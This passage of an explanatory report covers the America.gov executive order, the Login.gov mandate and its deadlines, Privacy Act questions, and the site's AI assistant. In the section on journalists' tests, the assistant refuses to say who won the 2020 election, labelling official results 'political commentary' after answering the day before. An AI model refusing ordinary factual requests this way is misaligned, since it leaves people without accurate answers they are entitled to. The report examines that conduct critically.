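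The two duties also apply to different services. According to MeriTalk, the Login.gov mandate covers public-facing websites that individuals use on their own behalf. It excludes services used only by organisations or by people acting for an organisation or another person, although OMB encourages agencies to extend Login.gov to these where appropriate. MeriTalk mentions no minimum number of users. A small service may therefore have to adopt Login.gov but not connect to America.gov. The reverse could be true of a busy service for businesses, if OMB counts businesses as users.

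People who act for someone else could have difficulty using America.gov. A daughter who manages her father's benefits may use a service large enough to be on the site, but the common sign-in rules do not require agencies to accommodate her if they offer help for representatives through a separate service. Agencies will need a way to record that one person is authorized to act for another before such families can rely on the site.

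### Deadlines

Bureaucracy Times reports one deadline in the order itself: OMB has 90 days to issue its implementation memo. Counting from 29 September 2026, that period ends on Monday 28 December. The order also tells agencies to complete the work required by the Login.gov memorandum, so that memorandum's timetable applies too. OMB issued the memorandum on 31 August 2026, according to *Federal agencies directed to use Login.gov for public services* (2026). The later dates in the table are based on the periods MeriTalk gives.

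| Date | Responsible body | Task | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2026 | OMB | Issue the memo on carrying out the order | The order: 90 days |
| 28 April 2027 | Agencies | Assess the identity risks of public-facing digital services that use authentication or identity verification | Login.gov memorandum: 240 days |
| 31 August 2027 | Agencies | Adopt GSA's best practices for Login.gov | Login.gov memorandum: one year |
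| 31 August 2027 | Agencies with high-impact service providers | Put Login.gov on those providers' existing websites that fall under the mandate | Login.gov memorandum: one year |
| 31 August 2028 | Agencies | Put Login.gov on all other existing websites that fall under the mandate | Login.gov memorandum: two years |

The risk assessment comes early because it determines how much proof of identity a service should require. Changing the bank account that receives someone's pension requires far more proof than booking an appointment. An agency that connects its service before assessing the risk might have to rebuild the sign-in.

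The table lacks the most important date, the deadline for agencies to connect their covered services to America.gov, because neither Bureaucracy Times nor Greenberg Traurig gives one. OMB's memo will apparently have to set it. The memo is also the natural place to decide which services connect first, how to count users and how much of a transaction must happen on the site.

OMB will have to fit those decisions to the Login.gov timetable. Most services with more than 100,000 users probably belong to high-impact providers, which have until the end of August 2027 to adopt Login.gov. If many agencies use all that time, people could complete few tasks that require signing in on America.gov before late 2027. To show results sooner, OMB would have to choose services that already use Login.gov or bring some agencies' deadlines forward.

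### Three services tested against the definition

To decide whether a service is covered, an official would check whether an exception applies and then count how many people use the service in a year. The result differs for passport renewal, tax filing and a hypothetical grant programme.

Online passport renewal is a covered service because it belongs to the State Department, which has no exception, and has more than enough users. *Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery to Rebuild Trust in Government* reports that over 500,000 people applied through the limited pilot before the department paused it in March 2023. If the pilot began after Biden's order of December 2021, it ran for about fifteen months at most, or about 400,000 applicants a year. The service has since opened to the general public, so the current figure is very likely higher.

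Under the order, the State Department must connect its online passport renewal service to America.gov. At a minimum, people should be able to start a renewal there and sign in with Login.gov. If OMB requires that they be able to complete the whole renewal on America.gov, the site would also have to accept a photograph, take the fee and show the application's progress. The State Department's system would check the old passport and approve the new one.

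Filing a federal income tax return is not a covered service because the order exempts it by name, even though Americans file roughly 160 million individual returns a year. The exemption also avoids a conflict with how people file. Most use commercial software or a paid preparer, and the administration closed Direct File, the IRS's own free filing website, before the 2026 filing season. The IRS would still have to consider its other services separately, such as the page where people check on a refund.

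For the third case, suppose the Interior Department runs a grant programme to help homeowners clear brush that could feed a wildfire, and 60,000 people use it each year. Although no exception applies, the department does not have to connect the programme to America.gov because it has too few users. If homeowners sign in to a website to apply, the department must still add Login.gov by 31 August 2028, or a year earlier if a high-impact provider runs the programme.

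Whether the department has to connect the programme could depend on who counts as a user. Suppose the 60,000 are new applicants, and another 50,000 people return during the year to report on earlier grants. Counting both groups gives 110,000, and the department would have to connect the programme.

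## Signing in with Login.gov and the control of personal records

The order relies on M-26-18, the Login.gov memorandum that OMB had issued four weeks earlier, for most of the details about signing in. Login.gov opened in 2017 and now has more than 180 million users. With a single account, people have fewer passwords to remember, but one set of sign-in records can show which parts of the government they deal with.

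### The August 2026 memorandum

The memorandum covers websites that individuals use on their own behalf. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to follow the same rules for mobile apps. Vought uses the Paperwork Reduction Act's broad definition of "agency", so even a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission must offer Login.gov wherever individuals sign in, whether or not the order requires it to connect its services to America.gov.

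Agencies have separate duties for authentication, which recognises a returning account holder, and identity verification, which checks who that person is. A website that needs only authentication, for example to save someone's progress on a long form, must offer Login.gov as an option. An agency that cannot do this in time must send OMB a notice explaining why, with a personal certification from the agency's head, and share it with committees of Congress.

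If an agency also needs to verify the identity of a website's users, it must use Login.gov's verification service unless it determines that the service does not suit its users, risks or operations. The memorandum does not require certification in that case. An agency that doubts Login.gov's fraud checks can therefore avoid the verification service much more easily than the sign-in service.

The digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, set out a method for the identity risk assessments that agencies must carry out. An agency considers what harm an impostor could do, chooses one of several levels of assurance, adjusts the choice for its own users and keeps checking the results. Vought tells agencies to avoid burdens that the risk does not justify, and suggests tracking how many people pass the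 checks, how many give up and how long the checks take. Tracking these figures is sensible because an agency that measured only fraud would not notice when it turned away honest applicants.

NIST has 120 days, until 29 December 2026, to publish a resource that helps agencies apply this method. Agencies must finish their assessments 120 days later, on 28 April 2027, so any delay at NIST will cut into their time. Besides the 2027 and 2028 deadlines for installing Login.gov, the memorandum sets some less prominent ones:

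| Date | Responsible body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Agencies | Send OMB a list of all public-facing websites where people sign in |
| 29 November 2026 | GSA | Start meeting agencies at least quarterly to hear their views on Login.gov |
| 27 February 2027 | GSA | Publish a guide to installing Login.gov; hold an industry day on commercial identity technology; report to OMB on digital credentials, such as proof of veteran status |
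| 31 August 2027 | GSA, with NIST | Explore accepting identity checks that private companies have already done |
| End of February 2028 | Agencies with high-impact services | Report how many people use Login.gov and each alternative, and how well each performs |

GSA is leading the rollout and has promised agencies support teams, technical documentation and lower prices.

OMB had circulated a draft among agency leaders in August. FedScoop obtained a copy and described it the week before the final version came out, but its later article, *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use*, does not list any changes from the draft. One change may be the earlier deadline for high-impact services. Kimery (2026), in *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout*, wrote that agencies "now" have one year to put Login.gov on those websites, but "now" could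 also just mean that the deadline had become official.

### ID.me, CLEAR and other providers

Many people already sign in to federal websites through private companies. ID.me verifies people using an identity document, a selfie and a Social Security number. FedScoop reported that 21 federal agencies use it, including the Social Security Administration and Veterans Affairs. Medicare.gov lets people sign in with Login.gov, ID.me or CLEAR, which is best known for its airport security lanes. People who already had a Medicare account can keep their old login, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CMS touts early uses of new biometric verification tools for Medicare.gov* (2026).

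The memorandum lets agencies keep alternatives to Login.gov for existing users and for people whose needs Login.gov doesn't meet. Young people and Americans living abroad, for example, may have too few official records for Login.gov to verify them easily. Agencies must phase out any other alternatives and present Login.gov as the default for new accounts to everyone it can serve. The private companies' share of users will probably shrink over time, even on websites that keep them, because most new users will start with Login.gov.

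These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the administration's stated aim. In its fact sheet on the policy, the White House argued that people "should never have to leave the .gov domain" to deal with the government, but someone who signs in to Medicare.gov through ID.me leaves it. The memorandum sets no deadline for ending this.

The order builds on the memorandum in two places. Section 5(b)(iii) requires agencies to complete their Login.gov integration, which makes OMB's instruction a presidential one. Because the section refers to the memorandum, it presumably keeps the memorandum's exceptions. Section 4(b) requires GSA to integrate Login.gov into America.gov, "including using Login.gov as the authentication service", as quoted by Bureaucracy Times. The word "the" suggests that America.gov will have only one authentication service.

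A veteran who signs in to VA.gov with ID.me might therefore be able to keep doing so but need a second account for America.gov. Many veterans have already had to switch once. When Veterans Affairs decided to retire its older sign-in options, it estimated that the change would affect about 3 million veterans and other beneficiaries who used neither Login.gov nor ID.me for online health care, according to Biometric Update. GSA could spare people another switch by letting them bring an identity check from ID.me or CLEAR into Login.gov. The memorandum tells GSA to explore this option by August 2027 but does not require GSA to offer it.

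### One sign-in, step by step

Login.gov works much the same way on every website that uses it, so most of the future sign-in process for America.gov is predictable. Suppose a retired woman wants to change the bank account that receives her Social Security payments.

1. She asks America.gov how to do it, without signing in.
2. She chooses to make the change. America.gov sends her browser to Login.gov with a request that identifies the website and the level of proof it needs.
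3. She enters her email address and password, then a second proof such as a code from her phone.
4. If she has never verified her identity, Login.gov asks for an identity document and her Social Security number, and may ask for a photograph of her face. It checks these against government and commercial sources. If she has already passed the check at the required level, she skips this step.
5. Login.gov lists the details it is about to share and asks for her consent.
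6. Login.gov sends America.gov a confirmation, with an identifier for her account and the details she agreed to share.
7. The Social Security Administration receives her details, finds her record and decides whether to allow the change.

Each body would end up with different information:

| Information | Login.gov | America.gov | Social Security Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her question | No | Yes | Only if America.gov passes it on |
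| Her password | Yes | No | No |
| Her identity document | Yes | No | No |
| Her verified name and date of birth | Yes | If she consents | If she consents |
| The time of her sign-in | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she also signs in to its site |
| Her new bank account number | No | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Her payment history | No | Depends on the design | Yes |

The link between steps 6 and 7 is the least certain part. America.gov could send her browser to the Social Security website, which would use Login.gov to confirm who she is. She would not need to type her password again, and Login.gov would have a record that she had visited both sites. America.gov would not need to see the number of her new bank account.

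America.gov could instead show her the form and send her answers to the Social Security Administration. Login.gov might then record only that she had signed in to America.gov. But America.gov would handle her bank account number and could record which agency she had dealt with and why. Since officials want people to complete tasks on the site in 2027, some services will probably work this way. GSA operates both websites, so it would need a rule to keep their logs separate.

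GSA and OMB also have to decide whether America.gov will keep a profile of each person who signs in, and whether it will discard the questions someone asked before signing in or attach them to the account. The two websites also need limits on how long they keep their logs and on who outside GSA may search them. According to Bureaucracy Times, the order does not address the logs that use of the shared credential will create.

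### The promise not to create a central system of records

Section 2(c) of the order states that bringing access together in one place will not produce "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people", as quoted in Bureaucracy Times. "System of records" is a term from the Privacy Act of 1974 for a group of records about individuals that an agency controls and from which it retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the agency must actually look people up in this way, not merely be able to do so.

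The Privacy Act neither defines "centralized" nor bans central systems. An agency that keeps a system of records must publish a notice describing it, let people see and correct their own records, and get a person's written consent before disclosing them, unless one of a dozen exceptions applies. The broadest exception covers any "routine use" that the agency has listed in its notice and that is compatible with the reason it collected the information. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a foreign student with a Login.gov account has no rights under it.

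Whether the promise in section 2(c) holds depends on the records involved. It would hold easily for benefit records. If the Social Security Administration keeps control of its payment files and America.gov only displays them, there is no new system of records.

Profiles or half-finished applications stored on America.gov would be harder to reconcile with the promise. GSA would control them and look them up by account, which meets the Act's definition. If they covered services from many agencies, it would be hard to argue that the system was not centralised.

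Login.gov's account records already meet the definition, and GSA has published a Privacy Act notice for them. The order does not create that system, so section 2(c) can be literally true of it. But the order and the memorandum will make the system much larger and add many more agencies to it.

#### The objection about logs

Bureaucracy Times argues that the order disclaims a records system but requires an identity service, which is a different thing. Even if agencies kept all their own files, the blog argues, a single credential would open every one of them and leave a record of each sign-in. The blog presents this as its own inference. The argument is sound, and the Privacy Act's definition of a system of records makes it somewhat stronger, because a sign-in history that GSA can search by account is itself part of such a system.

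A person's sign-in history could show that they had signed in to a disability service every week, applied for disaster aid or checked an immigration case, though it would not contain their medical files or benefit payments. Login.gov already shows users a list of the services they have connected to their account, so it has to store at least that much. It encrypts each user's verified identity details with a key that depends on their password, which makes it hard for staff to browse those details but does not hide which services the person has used.

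GSA has a good reason to keep some logs. It can detect one device signing in to forty people's accounts in an afternoon only if it has a record that covers many accounts. The problem is common enough to justify the effort. Citing the Federal Trade Commission, the Government Accountability Office noted more than a million reports of identity theft and fraud in both 2022 and 2023. GSA could delete sign-in histories after a fixed period, let only fraud investigators search them, and publish a count of requests from other agencies.

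The administration most needs to answer the part of the objection about access by other agencies. The March 2025 order on information silos gives designated officials access to agencies' unclassified records to find fraud, and its wording appears to include sign-in logs.

Critics also cite the government's handling of other data. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accuses the government of unlawfully consolidating personal data over the past two years, first through DOGE and then by sharing agencies' data with immigration enforcement. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) argues that the Privacy Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight. Independent oversight is directly relevant to section 2(c), because that section only states a policy and no independent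 body is responsible for checking whether GSA follows it.

Agencies can also centralise their own records without going through America.gov. On 30 October 2026 the Social Security Administration published a notice for a new Client Data System, which combines earnings, benefits, marriage histories and staff notes on conversations with customers. *What Social Security’s new system Means for your personal information* (Percival, 2026) reported that the system covers everyone with a Social Security number and includes "high-risk" warnings that the notice does not define. Some of this is not new, as the agency has had a shared client database since at least 2007. Section 2(c) would not prevent such a system, because its promise covers only what unified access creates.

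#### The administration's replies

At the launch, Gebbia said that people can use America.gov without logging in and that the site does not track them. According to Bureaucracy Times, which cites reporting by Federal News Network and Robles, the site's privacy page includes a promise not to use web tracking or save conversations. This is good for someone who only wants to know how to replace a lost passport, because without an account or a saved conversation there is little information to keep on file.

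The launch remarks do not cover a person who signs in. America.gov must save an unfinished application so that the person can complete it later, and Login.gov must record sign-ins to detect stolen accounts. Bureaucracy Times concluded that the remarks were accurate about the question box but did not describe the larger service the order calls for.

For signed-in services, the administration relies mainly on consent. The memorandum tells agencies to use details from Login.gov to fill in forms if the user agrees and the law allows it. It also advises them to consider the privacy risks, especially if the person gave the information for another purpose. Many people would probably agree, since the White House reports that nearly two-thirds of surveyed Americans found it a hassle when agencies repeatedly asked for the same information. Their consent will mean more if those who refuse can still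 apply by typing in the details themselves.

### The identity plan for Medicare, Social Security and Veterans Affairs

The plan Mehmet Oz presented at the launch is the clearest example so far of how officials want to use Login.gov. According to Bureaucracy Times, people would prove who they are through Login.gov and share the result with three agencies: the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (which Oz leads), Social Security and Veterans Affairs. An older veteran may well deal with all three, and under the plan would not have to prove their identity to each one separately.

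Medicare.gov, Social Security and Veterans Affairs already accept Login.gov. The memorandum tells agencies to accept identity checks that Login.gov has already completed at the level they require. An agency that wants more protection against fraud should normally add it to its own system rather than reject the Login.gov credential. Much of the plan may therefore consist of getting three agencies to agree on a common level of proof.

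The accounts of the launch do not make clear when each agency would receive the information. If the veteran signs in to each website and consents to share a name and date of birth, the plan only makes an existing process more convenient. If one verification sent the details to all three agencies at once, Veterans Affairs could receive information about someone who had only meant to sign up for Medicare. Sharing the details this way would need a much clearer request for consent.

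It also matters whether the agencies will use the information only to confirm a person's identity or also compare the three agencies' files to see whether that person's benefits are consistent. The Privacy Act usually requires a written agreement between agencies before they run such a computer match to check eligibility. Officials who present the plan as a way to save people time should say whether they will also use it for these comparisons.

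### Login.gov's record on proving identity

All of this relies on Login.gov to check identities properly, but for several years it did not meet the standard that GSA claimed for it. In March 2023, GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled other agencies by telling them Login.gov met NIST's identity assurance level 2 (IAL2), as Nextgov reported. IAL2, the middle of three levels, required at the time a check that the applicant was the person on the identity document, for instance by comparing faces. Login.gov checked the document and the applicant's details but made no such comparison.

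Later in 2023, GSA promised to add facial recognition, and in April 2024 it announced an upcoming pilot. In a 2024 report, GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, found that GSA planned to align Login.gov with the guidelines but had not yet done so. GAO also found that GSA had not identified lessons from its pilot programmes. Most of the large agencies GAO surveyed were using Login.gov by then.

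Later that year an IAL2 option became generally available. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Debuts IAL2-Compliant Identity Assurance Offering for Login.gov*, its certification covers both remote and in-person identity checks. The option resolves the inspector general's main complaint for agencies that choose it. The August 2026 memorandum says Login.gov should maintain an independent assessment of its checks, so agencies should no longer have to rely on GSA's own claims about them.

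Login.gov now accepts mobile driver's licences, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Digital Government*, and GSA is working with the National Design Studio to redesign it. Sam Corcos, the Treasury Department's chief information officer, recently became Login.gov's acting head while keeping the Treasury post.

GAO reported in July 2026 that GSA had accepted many of its recommendations but still needed to address fraud threats and technical problems. Both will matter more as agencies carry out the order. A criminal who takes over a single account could get into a person's Medicare, Social Security and veterans' services, rather than just one agency's benefits. If Login.gov fails, people could lose access to many services at once, so agencies have a practical reason to keep a second way to sign in.

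## The AI assistant at the centre of America.gov

When America.gov opened on 29 September 2026, it only answered questions, so people could use it without a Login.gov account. They could type, speak or attach a document in a chat box on the home page, and an AI system wrote an answer with links to official pages. Officials plan to let people complete applications on the site from early 2027, which would make the assistant's mistakes more serious.

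### The launch event

Trump unveiled the site at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. WMAL's *Trump Unveils America.gov* (2026), republished from the Washington Times, describes a video of Americans struggling with phone calls and fax machines. Gebbia then demonstrated the site using the example of a woman who wants to change her last name and update her tax and passport details. Officials said roughly 40 million people a day visit federal websites for help.

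Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that from 2027 people would be able to apply for a passport entirely online and take their own photograph. Online applications would be open to first-time applicants and might start as early as this winter, according to *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026), an opinionated article on a small Nevada news site. The State Department wants most Americans to apply through America.gov by the end of 2027. Federal law has long required first-time applicants to swear an oath before an authorised person, so the department will need a way to administer the oath remotely or a change in the law.

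### Functions at launch and plans for 2027

On the first day, the assistant could compare Medicare plans and explain how to replace a Social Security card, register to vote, change an address or register a business, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). The site encouraged people to include their dates, state and circumstances in a question, since the right answer often depends on these details.

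People could also upload a PDF of a confusing letter from the IRS and get an explanation in plain English. This may have been the most useful function at launch, because an ordinary search engine cannot explain someone's own letter. According to the site, personal details would be removed from the document first.

The assistant does not give financial, tax or legal advice, but it is hard to tell from outside exactly what this rule excludes. When Scribner chose one of the site's suggested questions, about how to invest in a child's future, the assistant first said it could not give investment advice and then listed some common options, including Trump Accounts. Explaining a tax letter without giving tax advice requires a similarly fine distinction.

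Preview videos showed what officials want to add in 2027:

| Task | At launch | Planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a name after marriage | Explains the steps and where to go | One upload of the marriage certificate reaches every agency that needs it |
| Enrolling in Medicare | Explains how to enrol and compares plans | Collects records from Social Security, Veterans Affairs and Medicare with the person's permission, then submits and tracks the application |
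| Getting a passport | Explains the steps and where to go | Takes the applicant's details, photograph and payment |

Another video showed the site matching an uploaded résumé to federal job openings. The videos are demonstrations, and the tasks in them need different amounts of AI. A passport form needs almost none, since ordinary software can check that a date is valid and take a payment. Matching a résumé to jobs requires a system to judge what someone's experience is worth, and that judgment is much harder to check.

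Kniep also reported that the order does not let America.gov become the only way to get a service. Phone, post and walk-in offices remain, so someone who distrusts an AI-written answer can still ask a person.

### Who made the assistant and how it finds answers

The National Design Studio spent a year building the site with GSA, and Edward Coristine was the lead engineer. The site did not prominently identify its AI models at launch, but Gebbia said it uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to Wall Street Journal and CNBC reports cited by Scribner. The accounts of the launch do not cover how the site divides questions between the two models.

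America.gov's claim to turn "29,000 websites into one" is about searching, because the agencies' own websites still exist and the assistant gets its information from them. Like earlier totals, the figure depends on what counts as a website.

Assistants of this kind usually search a collection of official pages for passages related to the question, then use a language model to write an answer based on them. The search can find an outdated page, or the model can misstate a correct one. Links let people catch both kinds of error, but only if they read the linked pages, and the assistant is supposed to save them that work.

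Agencies therefore affect the assistant's accuracy even before they connect any transactions. If the Social Security Administration changes which documents it accepts but forgets to update one of its pages, America.gov may repeat the old list. Gebbia said that the site updates information in real time, but according to the site, it may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. That delay is harmless for passport rules but could matter after a hurricane, when the location of an aid centre can change within the day.

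### Tests of its answers

Journalists quickly began asking the assistant about claims that Trump has made. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports the results of an Associated Press test from launch day. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes tests by Axios staff in several states over two days. AFP asked similar questions on both days, and The Straits Times published its report as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

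| When | Source | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Weissert | Fraud in the 2020 election | Federal sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome |
| 29 September | Weissert | Trump running in 2028 | The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump has been |
| 29 September | Weissert | Cause of climate change | Recent warming comes largely from human emissions |
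| 29 September | Lotz | Barack Obama's birthplace | Hawaii |
| 29 September, later in the launch event | Weissert | The 2020 election again; Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refusal to answer political questions |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | The 2020 winner, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and Obama's birthplace | Refusal on all three |
| 30 September | The Straits Times | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refusal, after an answer the day before |
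| 30 September | The Straits Times | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, according to official price data |
| 30 September, afternoon | Lotz | The same three subjects as in the morning | Answers like those at launch |

All the substantive answers in the table are correct. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, also found that the assistant generally gave evidence-based answers on the first day, even where government records contradicted the administration. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted a screenshot of the answer that Biden had won and called it a straight answer from the Trump administration.

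The refusals are harder to defend. On the morning of 30 September the assistant told Lotz that it answered only questions about government services and "official information", and that election results were political commentary. But presidential election results are official information. The National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the electoral votes, and an Axios colleague in Arkansas got the correct totals, 306 for Biden and 232 for Trump, from America.gov that day.

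#### Why the answers changed

The evidence does not establish that the White House stopped the answers, although the headline on Weissert's article says it did. The White House did not explain the change, and in a statement to Axios it promised only to keep updating the site to give people accurate information. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the restrictions on the assistant.

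David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz several harmless explanations. Language models generate text partly at random, so a question on the border of what a model classifies as political may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. Some people may have received answers stored before a change while others received new ones.

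These explanations account well for the differences between users on 30 September, but less well for the first shift, when the Associated Press began getting refusals on several subjects during a single event. Somebody may have tightened the assistant's instructions that afternoon. But the site already had a general rule against giving campaign or party information, and a model could apply that rule too broadly without anyone changing it.

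Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, accepted that chance might be responsible but warned that the restrictions could also be making answers fit what the president or his party wants. Publishing the assistant's instructions, with a dated record of changes, would do much to settle the question. xAI, one of the site's suppliers, set a precedent in May 2025 when it began publishing Grok's instructions after an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

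#### What the tests leave out

These journalists mostly asked questions whose true answers would embarrass Trump. That is a fair test of political independence, but most people will visit the site with a practical problem, such as a lost card or a late payment. Correct answers about the 2020 election do not show how often the assistant gets the rules for survivor benefits right. Practical questions are also harder in some ways, because the answer can depend on someone's age, state, marital history and immigration status.

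Other governments have had trouble with such questions. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Britain's Government Digital Service tested an assistant for GOV.UK before offering it widely. Nearly 70% of users found its answers useful, according to results from January 2024, but the team judged them not accurate enough for an official site. The models available in 2026 are much better, so neither result predicts how well America.gov's assistant will work. But the British trial shows why user satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking answers, since people who ask about a rule usually do not know it.

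GSA is well placed to test the assistant properly because USAGov's contact centre has years of experience with what people ask. Agency staff could grade the assistant's answers to a few thousand of those questions. GSA would need to ask each question several times and in different words, since the Axios results varied with the wording as well as the user. It would also have to repeat the test after each change to the model or its instructions.

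### The order's promise about "super intelligence"

Section 2(e) of the America.gov order promises accuracy, reliability and transparency from any "super intelligence" that works with the site, according to Bureaucracy Times. Although superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people in AI research, in this section it means any AI because of another order that Trump signed the same day.

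Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in executive branch communications wherever the law permits, except in historical documents. According to Greenberg Traurig, the order keeps the existing legal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That definition covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*.

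The new name should therefore not exempt any system from existing rules on AI. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose changes to legislation.

The old definition is broad, so section 2(e) covers the chatbot and also less visible software, such as a program that ranks job openings or flags a suspicious application. The renaming creates a small practical problem for the assistant, because America.gov has to recognise both the old and new terms to find the right pages. Under the order, as quoted by Bureaucracy Times, the government "will not acknowledge" the old terms in applicable settings, but the public and most federal laws still use them.

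#### What would count as keeping the promise

Neither Bureaucracy Times nor Greenberg Traurig mentions a measure for section 2(e) or an official responsible for meeting it, though accounts this short could easily omit such details. GSA is the natural candidate for the job because it operates the site. OMB could assign the job and define the three terms in its implementation memo.

An accurate answer should match current law and agency policy, and include any condition that would change what the person does. A test of accuracy also has to count refusals, because otherwise GSA could raise the assistant's score by having it decline every difficult question, which would make the site less useful.

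A reliable assistant gives the same substantive answer to the same question, whoever asks it and wherever they are. On 30 September, the America.gov assistant refused a question about the 2020 election from an editor in New Jersey but answered it for a colleague in Arkansas. This inconsistency would be more serious if the question were whether a widow qualifies for a benefit.

The site was only partly transparent at launch. Its answers linked to sources, which is the most useful kind of transparency for an ordinary visitor. But the site did not prominently name its models, and when Axios asked about its restrictions, the assistant replied that it could not share its internal instructions. According to the site, third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. Even if true, this does not rule out influence by the White House, which is not a third party.

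The administration already has rules that could help define accuracy. Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to follow OMB guidelines on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when they buy language models, according to Greenberg Traurig. Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Neutrality means it should not slant its answers towards an ideology. Neither principle requires a model to avoid saying who won an election.

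But these guidelines work mainly through contracts with suppliers. Even if Google and xAI deliver models that meet both principles, GSA or the studio can then add instructions that make the assistant avoid a subject. Testing only the models would not reveal this, so section 2(e) needs a test of the finished site.

### OMB's rules on agencies' use of AI

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Stricter requirements apply to high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services.

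For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions close to real use
- assess its likely effects in writing, including the quality of its data
- monitor how it performs and whether it causes harm
- train the staff who operate it and give them suitable oversight
- offer people a human review and a way to appeal when the system contributes to a decision against them
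- seek feedback from the people who use it

Agencies had a year to make systems already in use meet these requirements or stop using those systems. That period ended in April 2026, well before America.gov opened. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system but must explain the decision in writing and report it to OMB.

The question-answering service that opened in September is probably not high-impact, because it explains how to apply for a benefit and agencies do not rely on its answers to decide who gets one. But a wrong answer can have the same effect as a wrong decision. Someone wrongly told that they do not qualify may never apply, and so will have no refusal to appeal. The memorandum's definition does not fit this case well, because the person, not the government, decided against applying. GSA would still be wise to test for such errors as if the stricter duties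 applied.

#### When the assistant helps with applications

Once people can apply through the site, the AI could affect agencies' decisions, depending on what it does. For example, a veteran might let America.gov collect military and work records for a Medicare application. If ordinary software copies the dates from an agency's database into the form, the AI has little influence on the outcome. But if a language model reads a scanned discharge paper and fills in the dates, a mistake could end up in the application and affect the agency's decision.

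The veteran is supposed to review the form before submitting it. This safeguard weakens if the form is long and the AI's answers are nearly always right, because people stop reading closely. The site could mark every answer the AI supplied and show the document it came from. Marking the answers would also protect the applicant, because federal forms commonly require people to certify that the information is true.

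A system that recommends approving or rejecting an application would clearly be high-impact, even if an official signs the decision. One that decides which applications get extra scrutiny for fraud would very likely be high-impact too. Matching a job seeker to openings is less clear. If every vacancy remains visible, the system only helps the person search, but if a hiring agency used the same scores to choose whom to interview, the stricter duties would apply.

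Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. GSA runs the assistant, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services handles Medicare, and the Social Security Administration and Veterans Affairs hold some of the records. If the veteran's application fails because the AI misread a date, each agency could reasonably blame another. Before the first applications go through, OMB should name one agency that must correct such errors and, where the law allows, restore the original filing date so that applicants don't lose months of benefits.

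## Carrying out the order since October 2026

By early December 2026, America.gov still did roughly what it had done at launch. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (5 November 2026) described it as mainly answering questions and linking to other federal websites. Since then, no agency appears to have announced that people can complete a covered service on the site.

OMB does not seem to have issued its implementation memo either. News coverage up to early December does not mention one, though OMB could have posted it without reporters noticing. The memo is not due until 28 December, but agencies need it to learn which of their services the order covers and how closely they must connect them. An agency that hires a contractor now risks paying for work that doesn't meet the requirements.

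In the meantime, the Login.gov memorandum required agencies to send OMB a list of their sign-in websites by 30 October, and GSA to start its regular meetings with the agencies by 29 November. Both steps take place inside the government, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they happened on time.

### Phase two and the first passports

Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, gave the fullest public account of the next steps in an interview with Fed Gov Today, which FedScoop reported. She called the launch phase one and said that connecting Login.gov is "one of the biggest things" in phase two. People would sign in to America.gov through Login.gov and then see the services available to them. These could be forms on America.gov or links to agency websites that accept the same sign-in. FedScoop gives no date for phase two.

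Bati expected the first people to apply for passports online in December 2026 and the service to reach most of the country by the end of 2027. As of 5 December, there was no report that applications had opened. The year between those two dates suggests that the State Department will start with a limited group, as it did with online renewal. That is sensible, because it had to pause the renewal pilot in 2023 to make changes.

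Passports are a good service to start with because one department takes the application and makes the decision, and it already has experience with online renewal. Bati also knows the department well, having worked there for 19 years before going to the studio on temporary assignment in July. A working passport application would be weaker evidence that the Medicare plan can work, because that plan needs records from three agencies.

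Bati stressed that the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" the functions people will reach through the site. GSA hosts the infrastructure, but each agency still makes its own decisions, so the studio cannot speed up a slow service alone. Bati said the site will gain capabilities as more agencies engage with the studio. This approach sounds more like the partnerships GSA sought in 2022 than a programme with deadlines, though it may change once OMB issues its memo.

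### Systems that cannot exchange data

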